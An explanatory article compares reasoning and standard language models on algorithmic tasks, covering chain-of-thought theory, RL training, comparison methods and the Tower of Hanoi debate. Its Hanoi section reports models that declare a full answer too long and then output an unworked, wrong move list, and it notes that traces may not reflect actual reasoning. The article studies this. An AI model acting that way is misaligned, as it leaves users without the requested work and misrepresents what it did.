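# How reasoning models and standard language models solve the same algorithmic problem, and what the differences show about generalisation

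## The two kinds of model and what counts as an algorithmic problem

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and produces text. Since late 2024, the companies that build these models have offered two kinds. A standard model answers a question directly or after a few short steps. A reasoning model writes out its working, sometimes tens of thousands of words, before giving its final answer. Researchers call this working a trace or a chain of thought.

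Reasoning models score far higher than standard language models in mathematics and programming, and in May 2026 one from OpenAI solved a famous open problem in mathematics. How they reach their answers is less clear. In *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026), John Pavlus contrasts that success with a critique by Apple researchers, who found that the accuracy of such models collapses under surprisingly simple conditions, and he considers the science unsettled.

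Researchers can compare the two kinds of model by giving both the same problem, one whose correct method is known exactly, and examining how each model reaches its answer. They have done this with long addition, ciphers, contest programming and puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi. The score alone is a poor guide to the method, because a model can get the right answer from memory or a lucky guess, or use a sound method and slip near the end. The method matters because it determines how the model does on problems nobody has tested yet.

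### One token at a time

A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. An answer of 200 tokens takes 200 of these runs, which are called forward passes.

Each pass has a limited depth. Nearly all current models are transformers, networks made of stacked layers that each work on the output of the layer below. A longer question gives each layer more to process in parallel but adds no layers, so a calculation in which every step needs the previous result still has to fit into the same stack. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, calculated upper bounds on the longest chain of dependent elementary operations in a single pass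 of Google's Gemma 3 models. For the largest model the bound is 11,662, and doubling the length of the text raises it by only 20. The number of useful reasoning steps in a pass is presumably much lower, because an elementary operation can be as small as one addition.

A model can get around this limit by writing out intermediate results. The next pass reads what has been written and can use all the layers again to continue from there. The written text therefore provides both extra sequential computation and a place to store results. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) compares each intermediate token to "a kind of recurrent state". It shows that the model gains little if the number of written steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, but gains real power on sequential problems if the number grows in proportion to that length.

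*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) later quantified the gain, proving that a fixed-depth transformer that writes T steps can solve any problem that a circuit of T logic gates can solve. With no limit on the number of steps, a transformer can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. In the usual proof, described in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), the written tokens record the machine's state and the contents of its tape, and the transformer carries out one machine step at a time.

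Those theorems concern what some transformer could do, which may differ from what a trained one does. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested trained transformers. In its hardest problem, the input lists a series of rearrangements of five objects, drawn from a set of 60, and the model has to name the single rearrangement that has the same effect as the whole series. A random guess is right one time in 60. Writing down the running result after each rearrangement solves every instance exactly. Small transformers trained to do this solved every length tested, from 8 to 128 rearrangements, but fell to chance when the researchers erased the written steps before the model answered. Transformers trained to answer at once did well on short lists, but their accuracy collapsed on long ones. Extra layers delayed the collapse to longer lists but did not prevent it.

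He and colleagues also erased the traces of openly available reasoning models on competition mathematics, and accuracy fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. This second result is weaker evidence about the limits of a single pass, because nobody knows how many of those problems one pass could solve, and these models were always trained with a trace. A trace can also be useful without being a true report of how the model reached its answer. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) points out that later passes may not use what earlier ones wrote.

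### Training on checkable answers

Well before 2024, users could get a standard model to write out steps by asking for them. Reasoning models came from reinforcement learning, in which the model produces attempts, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more probable. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced the first such model, o1. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for the strongest American high-school students, the company's standard model GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average and o1 solved 74%. o1's accuracy rose with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent on the trace. OpenAI did not publish the raw traces or the training recipe.

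The Chinese company DeepSeek published far more in January 2025. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describes how the company took a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and applied reinforcement learning to it with no worked examples at all. The result was R1-Zero. At each training step the model wrote 16 responses to each of 32 questions. A simple rule compared every final answer with the known one, or ran every program against test cases, and a further reward went to responses that kept the working-out and the answer in their proper places. The training program then scored each response against the others in its group:

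$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of response $i$. Suppose a correct answer has reward 1 and a wrong one 0, and 4 of the 16 responses are correct. Each correct response then gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the tokens of the correct responses more likely and those of the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are wrong, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the question, so the base model must already answer correctly some of the time. Over 10,400 steps, R1-Zero's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its traces also grew much longer, although no part of the reward was for length.

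DeepSeek-R1 itself had further training on sample traces in readable prose, and more reinforcement learning for general helpfulness and safety. Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, found a regular pattern in its traces. R1 restates the goal, breaks the problem down, reaches an interim answer, and then goes over the problem several more times, either trying another approach or re-checking the old one. On a simple mathematics problem they use to compare the two models, GPT-4o followed a single approach and did not check the result.

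The reward does not prescribe this pattern. DeepSeek deliberately left the reasoning unconstrained, hypothesising that human-defined patterns might keep the model from finding better ones. A correct answer therefore earns the same reward whether the model derived it soundly, remembered it or reached it by luck after several dead ends. In Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*, Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who peer-reviewed the R1 paper, finds it strange to train on outcomes alone and "delude yourself that it learned something about the process".

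That is a fair objection to inferring the procedure from the training method, but it does not show that the procedures are bad. A model rarely reaches the right answer by luck when a question has many possible answers, so over thousands of questions the reward favours methods that consistently work on that kind of question. The reward does not measure whether those methods work on other kinds. Researchers also disagree over whether the training creates new procedures or only makes the model use existing ones more often.

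### Thinking as a setting

By late 2026 the two kinds of model are rarely separate products. The companies call writing a trace "thinking", and users set how much of it the model does. OpenAI's developer documentation lists effort levels from "none" to "max", though not every model accepts them all. Anthropic's *Effort* gives five levels, from "low" to "max". For comparison purposes, a hybrid model with its thinking switched off is a standard model.

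Users can no longer turn off thinking in several leading models. GPT-6.2 Astra rejects any request that sets effort to "none", and the model table in Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5* marks thinking as "always on" for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. Google says developers cannot disable thinking on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Google Cloud lists only low, medium and high settings for the newer Gemini 4 Argon. DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* says users can still turn thinking off, though it is on by default.

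| Company | No off setting | Off setting available |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | GPT-5.5 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Haiku 5.5, at high effort or below |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 4 Argon | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| DeepSeek | | Current DeepSeek model |

This makes research harder, because running one model with thinking on and then off is among the cleanest comparisons available. A low setting is only a rough substitute for turning thinking off. Anthropic describes effort as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget", and Google warns that even its "minimal" level does not guarantee that thinking is off. Outsiders often cannot read the full trace either. OpenAI's interface does not show it, and Google's offers summaries. Anyone who wants complete traces has to rely largely on open models such as DeepSeek's.

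Even within a single model, turning on reasoning can change both the method and the amount of computation used. When the research group Epoch AI examined Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025, turning on extended thinking multiplied the number of output tokens by 10 to 20.

### What makes a problem algorithmic

A problem is algorithmic if it has exact rules, one finite procedure solves every instance, and a machine can check the answer. An instance is one concrete version of the problem, and its size is the number that sets its scale, such as the length of a list to be sorted. Sorting a list is an algorithmic problem. Writing a good short story is not, because no procedure is known to produce every good story and no machine can settle whether a story is good.

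Parity is a small example. The task is to decide whether a string of digits such as 10110100 contains an even or an odd number of ones. The general procedure starts with "even", reads from left to right and switches between "even" and "odd" at every 1. For this string it gives odd, odd, even, odd, odd, even, even, even, so the answer is "even".

A system that relies on recall could instead store all 256 strings of eight binary digits with their answers and look up the right row. It would never make a mistake on eight digits, so no score on eight-digit strings could distinguish it from a system that counts. The counting procedure handles a ninth digit with one more step, but the table has no rows for nine-digit strings. A table for 40 digits would need about 1.1 trillion rows. Brown-Cohen and colleagues had to rule out such tables when they defined the depth of a network, because a big enough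 table can replace any computation.

Shortcuts fall between counting and pure recall. A shortcut is a procedure that gives the right answer on the instances tested without the step the problem was meant to test. Suppose every test string that ends in 0 has an even number of ones, and every string that ends in 1 has an odd number. A system that reads only the last digit then scores 100%.

### Four kinds of generalisation

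A model generalises when it solves instances that differ from those in its training data. The instances can differ in size, wording, rarity or kind, and a model that handles one sort of difference may fail on another.

Larger instances are the easiest change to make and to measure. The shell-game transformers failed on larger instances when they answered at once, but not when they wrote a running result. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) describes an early experiment in which written steps raised accuracy on evaluating polynomials from 8.8% to 20.1% and helped even more with additions longer than those in training. However, writing out the steps takes more computation as instances grow. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) cites a proof that, for one simplified class of transformer, the number of written steps needed for parity grows at least in proportion to the length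 of the string.

A problem can be reworded without changing the underlying task. Suppose a lamp is off, eight people walk past in turn, and some of them press the switch. Working out whether the lamp is on at the end is the parity problem again, but without digits, so a system whose method depends on seeing ones and zeros may not recognise it.

Another test uses rarer inputs but keeps their size and the wording of the problem the same. The string 10000000 is 128 in binary and must appear on a great many web pages, while 10110100 appears on far fewer. Counting is no harder for the rarer string, except that the running answer changes more often. A large gap in accuracy between common and rare inputs of equal difficulty is therefore a sign that the model is recalling answers.

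The most distant form of generalisation is to new kinds of problem, for instance from parity to finding a way through a maze, or from mathematics to planning a delivery route. The evidence on this is mixed. Epoch AI compared reasoning models with standard counterparts across many benchmarks and found essentially no gain on about a tenth of them. On most of the others the gain exceeded five percentage points, and the gains looked largest in domains such as mathematics and programming. But benchmarks mostly consist of closed questions with easily checked answers, and reinforcement learning works best on such questions, so Epoch AI leaves open how far the gains extend to other work.

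### Performance and competence

Performance is the score on a test, and competence is the general ability the test is meant to measure. The lookup table for parity has perfect performance on eight digits but no competence at counting.

A model's score also depends on the testing method. On the same AIME papers, o1 scored 74% with one attempt per problem, 83% when OpenAI took the most common answer among 64 attempts, and 93% when a learned scoring function chose among 1,000 attempts. A token limit can lower a score. According to OpenAI's documentation, a response stops when it reaches the limit, possibly before any visible answer. A grader would mark a response without an answer wrong, even if its reasoning was sound.

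Kambhampati says it is impossible, in general, to tell whether a system is reasoning or using memory. That is close to true for a fixed set of published problems, since the answers may be in the training data. Algorithmic problems make the two easier to tell apart, because a researcher can generate new instances of any size and different procedures fail in different ways. The eight-digit table fails completely at nine digits. A system that counts but misreads one digit in a hundred declines slowly. It gives the right parity about 93% of the time at eight digits and about 57% at a hundred, which is close to chance, even though it uses the correct procedure throughout.

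## How to compare the procedures of two models

To find out whether two models solve a problem the same way, researchers first choose models that differ in little besides reasoning. They give both a comparable amount of computation, draw many answers from each, extract the procedure behind every answer and sort the procedures by type. Then they change the problem and check whether the same procedure still appears and works. Published studies usually do some of these steps carefully and skip others.

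### Matched pairs

A matched pair is a reasoning model and a standard model built on the same base model. DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 are a matched pair because DeepSeek built both on DeepSeek-V3-Base. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o are not matched. They come from different companies and were trained on different text, and either difference could explain why R1 checks its work and GPT-4o does not.

Marjanović and colleagues gave V3 and R1 two tasks with long inputs. R1 scored 45.2% and V3 33.8% on answering questions from several long documents, and both scored 36.6% on writing code for a large existing program. The results for this matched pair suggest that reasoning helped with the documents and made no difference to the code. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, a standard model, beat both on the two tasks, with 63.2% and 38.2%, so someone who compared only R1 with Gemini might have concluded that reasoning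 hurts on long inputs.

Even this pair differs in more than reinforcement learning. R1 was also trained, late in the process, on about 800,000 written examples, 600,000 of which showed reasoning, so a habit in its traces may come from imitating those examples rather than from reinforcement learning. Comparing a hybrid model with its thinking switched on and off avoids part of this problem, because the network is the same in both conditions.

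### Equal samples and equal tokens

Two matched models still generate very different numbers of tokens per answer. Suppose a standard model uses 500 tokens per answer and is right 30% of the time, while a reasoning model uses 8,000 and is right 80% of the time. The standard model could produce 16 answers with the same 8,000 tokens. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one is correct is $1 - 0.7^{16}$, or 99.7%.

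Comparing two models at equal numbers of samples shows which one to trust with a single question, but comparing them at equal numbers of tokens is a better test of whether the reasoning model has a better procedure or has simply used more computation. The 99.7% figure favours the standard model, though, because it counts a success even if nobody can tell which of the 16 answers is right. If the answers are computer programs with tests, a machine can pick out the correct one. Without such a checker, a researcher might take the most common answer, which can be wrong if most of the wrong answers share one mistake.

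The chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct is called pass@k. Researchers do not know a model's true success rate, so they draw $n$ samples, count the $c$ correct ones and compute

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The denominator counts the ways to pick $k$ of the $n$ samples, and the numerator counts the picks that contain only wrong answers. If 3 of 10 samples are correct, 21 of the 252 ways to pick 5 contain only wrong answers, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or 0.917. This formula is correct on average whenever $n$ is at least $k$. Computing $1 - 0.7^5$ from the observed rate of 30% instead gives 0.832. That method gives results that are too low on average, because chance errors in the observed rate do not cancel after taking the power.

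The choice of $k$ can reverse the ranking of two models. For example, in ten samples on each of two problems, a reasoning model might solve one problem every time and the other never, while a standard model solves each problem three times. At $k = 1$, the reasoning model leads by 50% to 30%. At $k = 5$, it still scores 50%, but the standard model scores 92%.

Real models also score very differently on the two measures. In *SHAPE of Thinking*, Song, Song and colleagues (2026) drew 16 answers per problem from a small model trained on R1's outputs. Averaged over five sets of mathematics problems, 46.9% of its answers were correct, but it solved 69.1% of the problems at least once.

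### Simulators and graphs

The most objective way to check a solution to a puzzle with exact rules is to run it in a simulator, which tracks the puzzle's state, applies each move the model proposes and stops at the first illegal one. The Apple researchers checked Tower of Hanoi solutions this way. The method needs almost no human judgement and locates the first error exactly. It cannot show how the model chose its moves, because the simulator gives the same result whether the model memorised them or derived them afresh.

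Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models*, extended the check from the final solution to the trace. Their software splits a trace into single claims, such as that a certain Sudoku cell contains a 9, and a simulator marks each checkable claim true or false. A language model then links every claim to the earlier claims it follows from. The result is a graph that runs from the first observations to the solution, with side branches for abandoned ideas and checks.

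The study tested GPT-5 and three open reasoning models on 21 kinds of grid puzzle at four levels of difficulty, with five puzzles of each kind at each level. GPT-5 solved 83.8% of the easiest puzzles and 5.7% of the hardest, while its average output grew from about 4,200 tokens to 19,900. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, one of the open models, solved 77.1% of the easiest and 1.0% of the hardest, and used three times as many tokens as GPT-5 on the hardest level. The study's graphs use only the open models' reasoning traces, because GPT-5's are hidden.

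To compare graphs, Berdoz and colleagues defined an efficiency score:

$$\eta = \frac{\log|V| - H}{\log|V| - \log|C^*|}$$

Here $|V|$ is the number of claims in the graph and $|C^*|$ is the smallest number of claims needed to state the solution. $H$ measures how widely the reasoning spreads, based on walks that start from a random observation and follow links at random until they run out. $H$ is low if a few claims receive most of the visits and high if the visits are spread over many. For a graph of 64 claims whose solution needs 8, the score is 0 if the visits spread evenly over all 64. If they spread evenly over only 16, the score is (6 − 4)/(6 − 3), or 0.67, using base-2 logarithms.

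The score can distinguish between traces that reach the same correct answer. Qwen3 235B, an open model from Alibaba, solved the same instance of Tents (a puzzle about placing tents next to trees) twice, once by a focused chain of deductions and once by a diffuse search. Across traces, efficiency had essentially no correlation with the number of tokens (r = −0.05), so a long trace is weak evidence of either a good or a bad procedure. Longer traces did, however, contain more checking relative to solving (r = 0.53).

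The links are the least reliable part of the graph. The researchers checked 200 deductions by hand and found that 75.5% were fully correct, counting a single missing premise as an error. Efficiency changed by only 1.9% when they used other language models to extract the claims, so averages over many graphs are more trustworthy than any one link, although different extractors may make the same mistakes.

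### Counting strategies

Researchers can use a simulator only when a model's output contains moves or claims that the simulator can check. For contest mathematics, they have to read the solutions and decide which ones use the same idea.

A problem from *Beyond Accuracy* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows what such a decision involves. A child has 2 red, 3 blue and 4 green cubes and builds towers of eight, leaving one cube out. How many different towers are possible? One strategy is to arrange all nine cubes and ignore the last, since the first eight determine its colour. That gives 9!/(2!·3!·4!) = 1,260. Another is to split the towers into cases by the colour left out and add the results, which gives 280 + 420 + 560 = 1,260. GPT-5.4 instead counted every possible colouring of eight cubes and subtracted those with too many cubes of at least one colour. The coders classified this as splitting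 into cases, but another coder could reasonably have called it a third strategy.

Yang and colleagues collected human solutions to 80 American contest problems from the Art of Problem Solving website and grouped them into 217 strategies. On 30 of the problems, pairs of human coders worked independently and agreed 93.3% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.865. The researchers then asked four reasoning models for one solution to each problem and, separately, for several distinct ones.

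| Model | Correct when asked for one solution | Distinct valid strategies | Human strategies recovered, of 217 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 184 | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 98.8% | 152 | 128 |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.2% | 151 | 130 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.0% | 110 | 100 |

The four models are within five percentage points of each other on accuracy, but Gemini produced two-thirds more strategies than Claude. Together, the models found 50 valid strategies that were missing from the human list. Each repeated run added fewer new strategies. On a subset of 20 problems with 55 human strategies, the best model found 39 of them after three runs.

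These labels are less certain than the human ones. GPT-5.4 and a smaller Gemini model labelled the strategy in each of the 924 solutions, some of which GPT-5.4 had written itself. The two models agreed 85.4% of the time, and people settled the disagreements. In a sample of solutions where the models agreed, human coders chose the same strategy 84.7% of the time.

The gap between models and humans is also hard to interpret, because the human list pools the ideas of a whole community, and nobody tested how many strategies a single contestant would find. The models had unequal token budgets. Because the test included no standard model, the counts cannot show whether training to reason widens or narrows the range of strategies a model finds. The counts measure which procedures a model can produce on request, but it may use only one of them when it is not asked for alternatives.

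### Labelling heuristics and changing the problem

Strategy labels apply to one problem at a time. Song and colleagues wanted labels that work for any mathematics problem, so they drew up a fixed list of eleven heuristics from research on mathematics teaching, including working backward, splitting into cases, arguing by contradiction and checking. Their method, SHAPE, divides a trace into units that each serve one purpose and labels each unit with one or more heuristics, or with a category such as "routine computation". Counting the labels gives a profile, which is the share of each heuristic in the trace.

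Such labels can separate a poor choice of procedure from a mistake in carrying it out. Song and colleagues trained one small Qwen model in two ways and asked both versions for the chance that three different numbers from 1 to 6 can be the sides of a triangle. One version used a sound procedure, checking all 20 combinations, but answered 8/20 because it wrongly accepted 2, 3 and 5. Those lengths form only a flat line, since 2 + 3 = 5. The other version grouped the impossible combinations by their longest side, counted 13 and correctly answered 7/20.

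To test the labels, four of the researchers coded 48 traces together, 1,598 units in all. Some units were hard to classify. In one, a model tried its counting method on a smaller range of numbers, and the coders at first disagreed about whether it was exploring, simplifying or checking. After discussion they kept all three labels, because the model was doing all three. The best AI labeller, Grok 4.1 Fast, scored 77.2% against the human labels on F1, a measure that penalises both missed and false labels. The open model Qwen3.5-27B scored 70.4%. Both scored higher on a second statistic, AC1, at about 0.9 out of 1. But AC1 also counts agreement that a heuristic is absent, and most heuristics are absent from any given unit.

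The researchers then used the profiles to see what happens to a model's procedure when the problem changes. They took 115 hard problems, each with two rewritten versions that change few words. The simple version keeps the original solution method, while the hard version requires a different one. Earlier work had attributed failures on the hard versions to models reusing a method they had learned. If that fully explained the failures, a model's profile should stay much the same on the hard versions while its accuracy drops.

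All six reasoning models did worse on the hard versions than on the simple ones, and their profiles changed more. Qwen3-8B solved 94% of the simple versions and 84% of the hard ones. Its profile moved 0.043 from the original on the simple versions and 0.066 on the hard ones, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means no heuristics in common. The models therefore changed their mix of heuristics, but not necessarily to a suitable method, since a model that is stuck may also try more things. The shift was already visible in the first five units of each trace, so struggling late in the trace is unlikely to explain all of it.

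Song and colleagues also compared correct solutions from four base models with correct solutions from versions of those models trained by reinforcement learning. They drew a small neighbourhood around the profile of each base-model solution and counted how many neighbourhoods contained a solution from the trained version. The share was 71% for the Olmo 3 pair and between 87% and 95% for the other three. For two pairs of unrelated base models, it was 35% and 44%. The trained versions evidently solve problems largely with mixes of heuristics that their base models already used. But a profile ignores order, so two procedures that use the same heuristics in a different sequence would look identical.

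### What traces show about the two kinds of model

Most large studies of traces include only reasoning models, so there is little direct evidence of how their procedures differ from those of standard models. *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (2025) reports a small comparison using a game in which players combine elements to discover new ones. DeepSeek-R1 repeated known combinations less often than standard models did, though it explored less effectively than humans or OpenAI's o1. This evidence comes from the models' actions, so it does not depend on whether their traces are accurate. However, the models were not matched pairs.

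Marjanović and colleagues studied R1's traces in much more detail. They used GPT-4o to divide 400 traces into stages, then inspected the results. R1 spent about the same length on defining the problem in all four kinds of task they examined. The tasks differed mainly in how often and at what length R1 went back over its first answer. Many of these later passes returned to an idea R1 had already examined, a pattern the researchers call rumination, and verbatim repetition increased with the difficulty of the mathematics. Qwen3's traces looked similar to R1's, but those of gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, were very different.

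*Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (2025) has the largest collection of labelled traces. Li, Kargupta and colleagues listed 28 elements of thinking known from psychology, such as setting goals, checking a step and working backward, and used GPT-4.1 to search for them in about 192,000 traces from 18 models. They compared these with 1,346 recordings of people thinking aloud as they worked on 30 problems that 15 of the models also solved. The study compares reasoning models with people and with each other, but includes no standard models.

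In the same study, people's reasoning was much less coherent when they got a problem wrong, scoring an average of 1.02 out of 2 for coherence, compared with 1.81 when they were right. For models the difference was only 0.18, so a coherent trace is little evidence that the reasoning worked. Checking was a better sign, as the share of reasoning devoted to verifying individual steps was 71% lower in incorrect model traces than in correct ones.

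Li and colleagues also told models to follow the order of elements typical of successful traces. For the strongest models, this raised accuracy by 9.7 points on open-ended problems such as dilemmas. On algorithmic problems, the gain was 1.2 points with a standard error of 2.6, which is indistinguishable from zero. Perhaps the models could already choose the right procedure for algorithmic problems, and their failures were mistakes in carrying it out.

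This study shows why small comparison groups call for caution. Its first version had only 54 human traces. Based on that version, The Decoder's *New study maps how AI models think* reported that people used hierarchical organisation, backward reasoning and reframing far more often than models did. In the revised version, which has 1,346 human traces and adjusts scores for length, all three are more common in the models. The problems also changed, so the reversal has no single obvious cause.

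### Overthinking

Overthinking means continuing to work after finding a correct solution. In an example from Marjanović and colleagues, R1 had to count the ways to seat eight people at a round table if three of them insist on sitting together. R1 treated the three as a block and got 720, which is right. It then fixed one person's seat and got 240, went back and forth between the two results, and on a later pass got 480.

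Unnecessary reasoning is easiest to see on simple problems. R1 wrote an average of 1,388 tokens on grade-school word problems. When the researchers cut its traces off at various limits and made it answer immediately, they could remove nearly half of the tokens with little loss of accuracy.

It is harder to establish whether the extra work also causes errors. Marjanović and colleagues sampled 50 traces for each of 30 AIME problems and found that, on many problems, accuracy rose with trace length up to a point and then fell. They found the same pattern when the model multiplied numbers with 7 to 11 digits. Difficulty alone does not explain the fall, because they compared traces for the same problem or for multiplications of similar size. But a model that makes a mistake early will also write a long trace, and in that case the error caused the length. Only traces that reached the right answer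 and then abandoned it show that overthinking causes errors.

A model's first answer may be wrong, so some checking is reasonable even after a correct solution. Suppose a check corrects half of all wrong answers and spoils 1% of right ones. If the first answer is right 80% of the time, checking gains 10 percentage points of accuracy and loses 0.8. If the first answer is right 99% of the time, it gains 0.5 points and loses about 1. Checking that raises accuracy on a hard contest problem can therefore lower it on an easy one.

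## Tower of Hanoi: a failure to plan or a failure to write out the moves

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes, with the largest at the bottom. The aim is to move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one.

The standard solution is recursive, which means that it solves the puzzle by solving smaller copies of it. To move N disks from peg 0 to peg 2, move the top N − 1 disks to peg 1, move the largest disk to peg 2, then move the other N − 1 disks on top of it. Moving N − 1 disks is the same puzzle with one disk fewer, so the same instructions apply until a single disk is left. If $T(N)$ is the number of moves, then

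$$T(N) = 2T(N-1) + 1 = 2^N - 1$$

Solving the Tower of Hanoi takes at least 7 moves with three disks, 255 with eight and 1,023 with ten, because the largest disk cannot move until all the others are stacked on the one remaining peg.

Each move is easy to find. The smallest disk moves on every odd-numbered turn, always in the same direction around the pegs. On every even-numbered turn, only one legal move is possible without moving the smallest disk. The hard part is doing this hundreds of times without a mistake. The puzzle therefore requires both planning (finding the method) and execution (carrying it out). A model scores zero if it has no method or if it makes a single mistake, even as late as move 200.

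Critics and defenders of reasoning models have argued since June 2025 about whether the models fail at planning the solution or at writing out the moves. For the models of that year, the evidence points mostly to writing out the moves, although some models also stopped before making a serious attempt.

### Apple's experiment

The argument began with *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), which used four puzzles to compare two matched pairs of models: Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without thinking, and DeepSeek's R1 and V3. The Apple researchers took 25 answers from each model at each puzzle size and allowed up to 64,000 tokens per answer. For Hanoi, the model had to list every move in a form such as [1, 0, 2], which moves disk 1 from peg 0 to peg 2. A simulator checked the moves, and one illegal move made the answer wrong, but a legal list longer than necessary still counted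 as correct.

On the smallest puzzles, the standard models matched or beat the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models did better. On the largest, both kinds scored zero, and the standard models still failed when given enough extra attempts to match the reasoning models' total tokens. With thinking on, Claude solved nearly every five-disk Hanoi puzzle, but the accuracy of reasoning models began to collapse at seven or eight disks.

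Shojaee and colleagues also extracted every complete solution that Claude wrote while thinking and ran each one in the simulator. With one to four disks, solutions early in the trace were right more often than later ones, which is a sign of overthinking. With five to seven disks, later solutions were right slightly more often. With eight or more, almost none were right at any point in the trace.

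Reasoning models also used more tokens as the puzzles grew, until the puzzles neared the size at which accuracy collapsed. Their traces then became shorter, although most were far below the token limit. The drop was steepest for OpenAI's o3-mini and mildest for Claude. The researchers took the drop as a sign of a built-in limit on how much reasoning the models can put into a problem.

In another experiment, they added the recursive algorithm to the prompt, so the model only had to follow it, but the collapse still came at about the same size. They found the same on Checker Jumping, a puzzle in which N red and N blue checkers must swap sides along a line with one empty space. A checker can slide forward into the space or jump forward over one checker of the other colour, but can never move back. The shortest solution takes $(N+1)^2 - 1$ moves.

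Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current approaches may face "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". They later revised the paper, answered their main critics in an appendix and published it at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. The published version also includes a comparison of a third pair of models, Alibaba's QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-32B.

### Whether the models ran out of room

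Lawrence Chan of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reran the Hanoi test on Claude 3.7 Sonnet within days of the paper's release. With nine or more disks, the model wrote that listing the moves would take too many tokens. It gave the correct algorithm, then produced a wrong list without working through the steps. In a critique that The Decoder summarised, Chan calls the shorter traces "evidence of good judgment" about a tedious and error-prone task.

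*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a more widely shared rebuttal, made the stronger claim that the answers would not fit within the token limit. Lawsen wrote it largely with Claude Opus 4 and, according to The Decoder, later called it a joke filled with errors. An early version put the largest puzzle that fits into 64,000 tokens at six or seven disks, because it wrongly assumed that a model rewrites the whole list of moves at every step. The corrected version counts 10 tokens per move and puts the limit at 12 or 13 disks. In that version, Lawsen concedes that the collapse comes well before this limit and argues that the models stop because they misjudge how much room they have.

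Shojaee and colleagues reply that the first wrong move comes far too early for the token limit to be the cause. With eight disks, it typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255, and with ten disks, around move 100 of 1,023. They also dropped all Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. The limit could still matter at 12 disks, because the prompt asked for the complete list of moves in the trace and again in the answer, about 82,000 tokens in total at Lawsen's rate. At eight disks, the two lists take only about 5,100 tokens, so the limit does not explain the collapse there.

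Models can still stop early when they have plenty of room to write out the moves. To measure how often this happens, Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context*, gave six reasoning models 30 Hanoi puzzles at each of nine sizes. They used language models to search the traces for remarks that the full answer would be too long or impractical to write out. They call this behaviour "context anxiety".

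| Model | Solved, 5 disks | Solved, 8 disks | Solved, 10 disks | Failures with a remark about length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 98% | 41% | 8% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95% | 29% | 5% | 66.3% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 96% | 34% | 7% | 41.6% |
| o4-mini | 99% | 61% | 22% | 19.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 55% | 16% | 10.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 22% | 3% | 5.1% |

The accuracy figures are approximate, since some do not correspond to a whole number of puzzles out of 30, but they are clear enough to show that giving up is only part of the explanation. Most failed answers from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and R1 included a remark about length, which fits Chan's observation and the shorter traces the Apple researchers found. Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers almost never included one, yet it did worst at eight and ten disks.

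The remarks also don't reliably show why the model failed. Compared with human judgements on 50 traces, the automatic detector flagged a remark in 21% of the traces that had none and missed 20% of those with one. In some cases the model was right that the full answer would not fit. Igbinedion and colleagues estimate that Claude models need about 25 tokens per move in the format they used, so a 12-disk answer takes about 102,000 tokens, but they capped Claude's output at 64,000.

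They then tried to train the behaviour away by training the small open model gpt-oss-20b on successful Hanoi traces that contained no remarks about length. On seven-disk puzzles, a size they left out of the training, the share of traces with such remarks fell from 63% to 34%. Accuracy rose from one puzzle in 30 to two in 30. The trained model wrote much longer traces before failing, so most of the attempts it no longer abandoned ended in mistakes.

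### How small errors add up

If a model gets each move right 99% of the time, independently of the other moves, it solves a puzzle of N disks with probability $0.99^{2^N-1}$.

| Disks | Moves | Success at 99% per move | Success at 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | effectively 0 | 2% |

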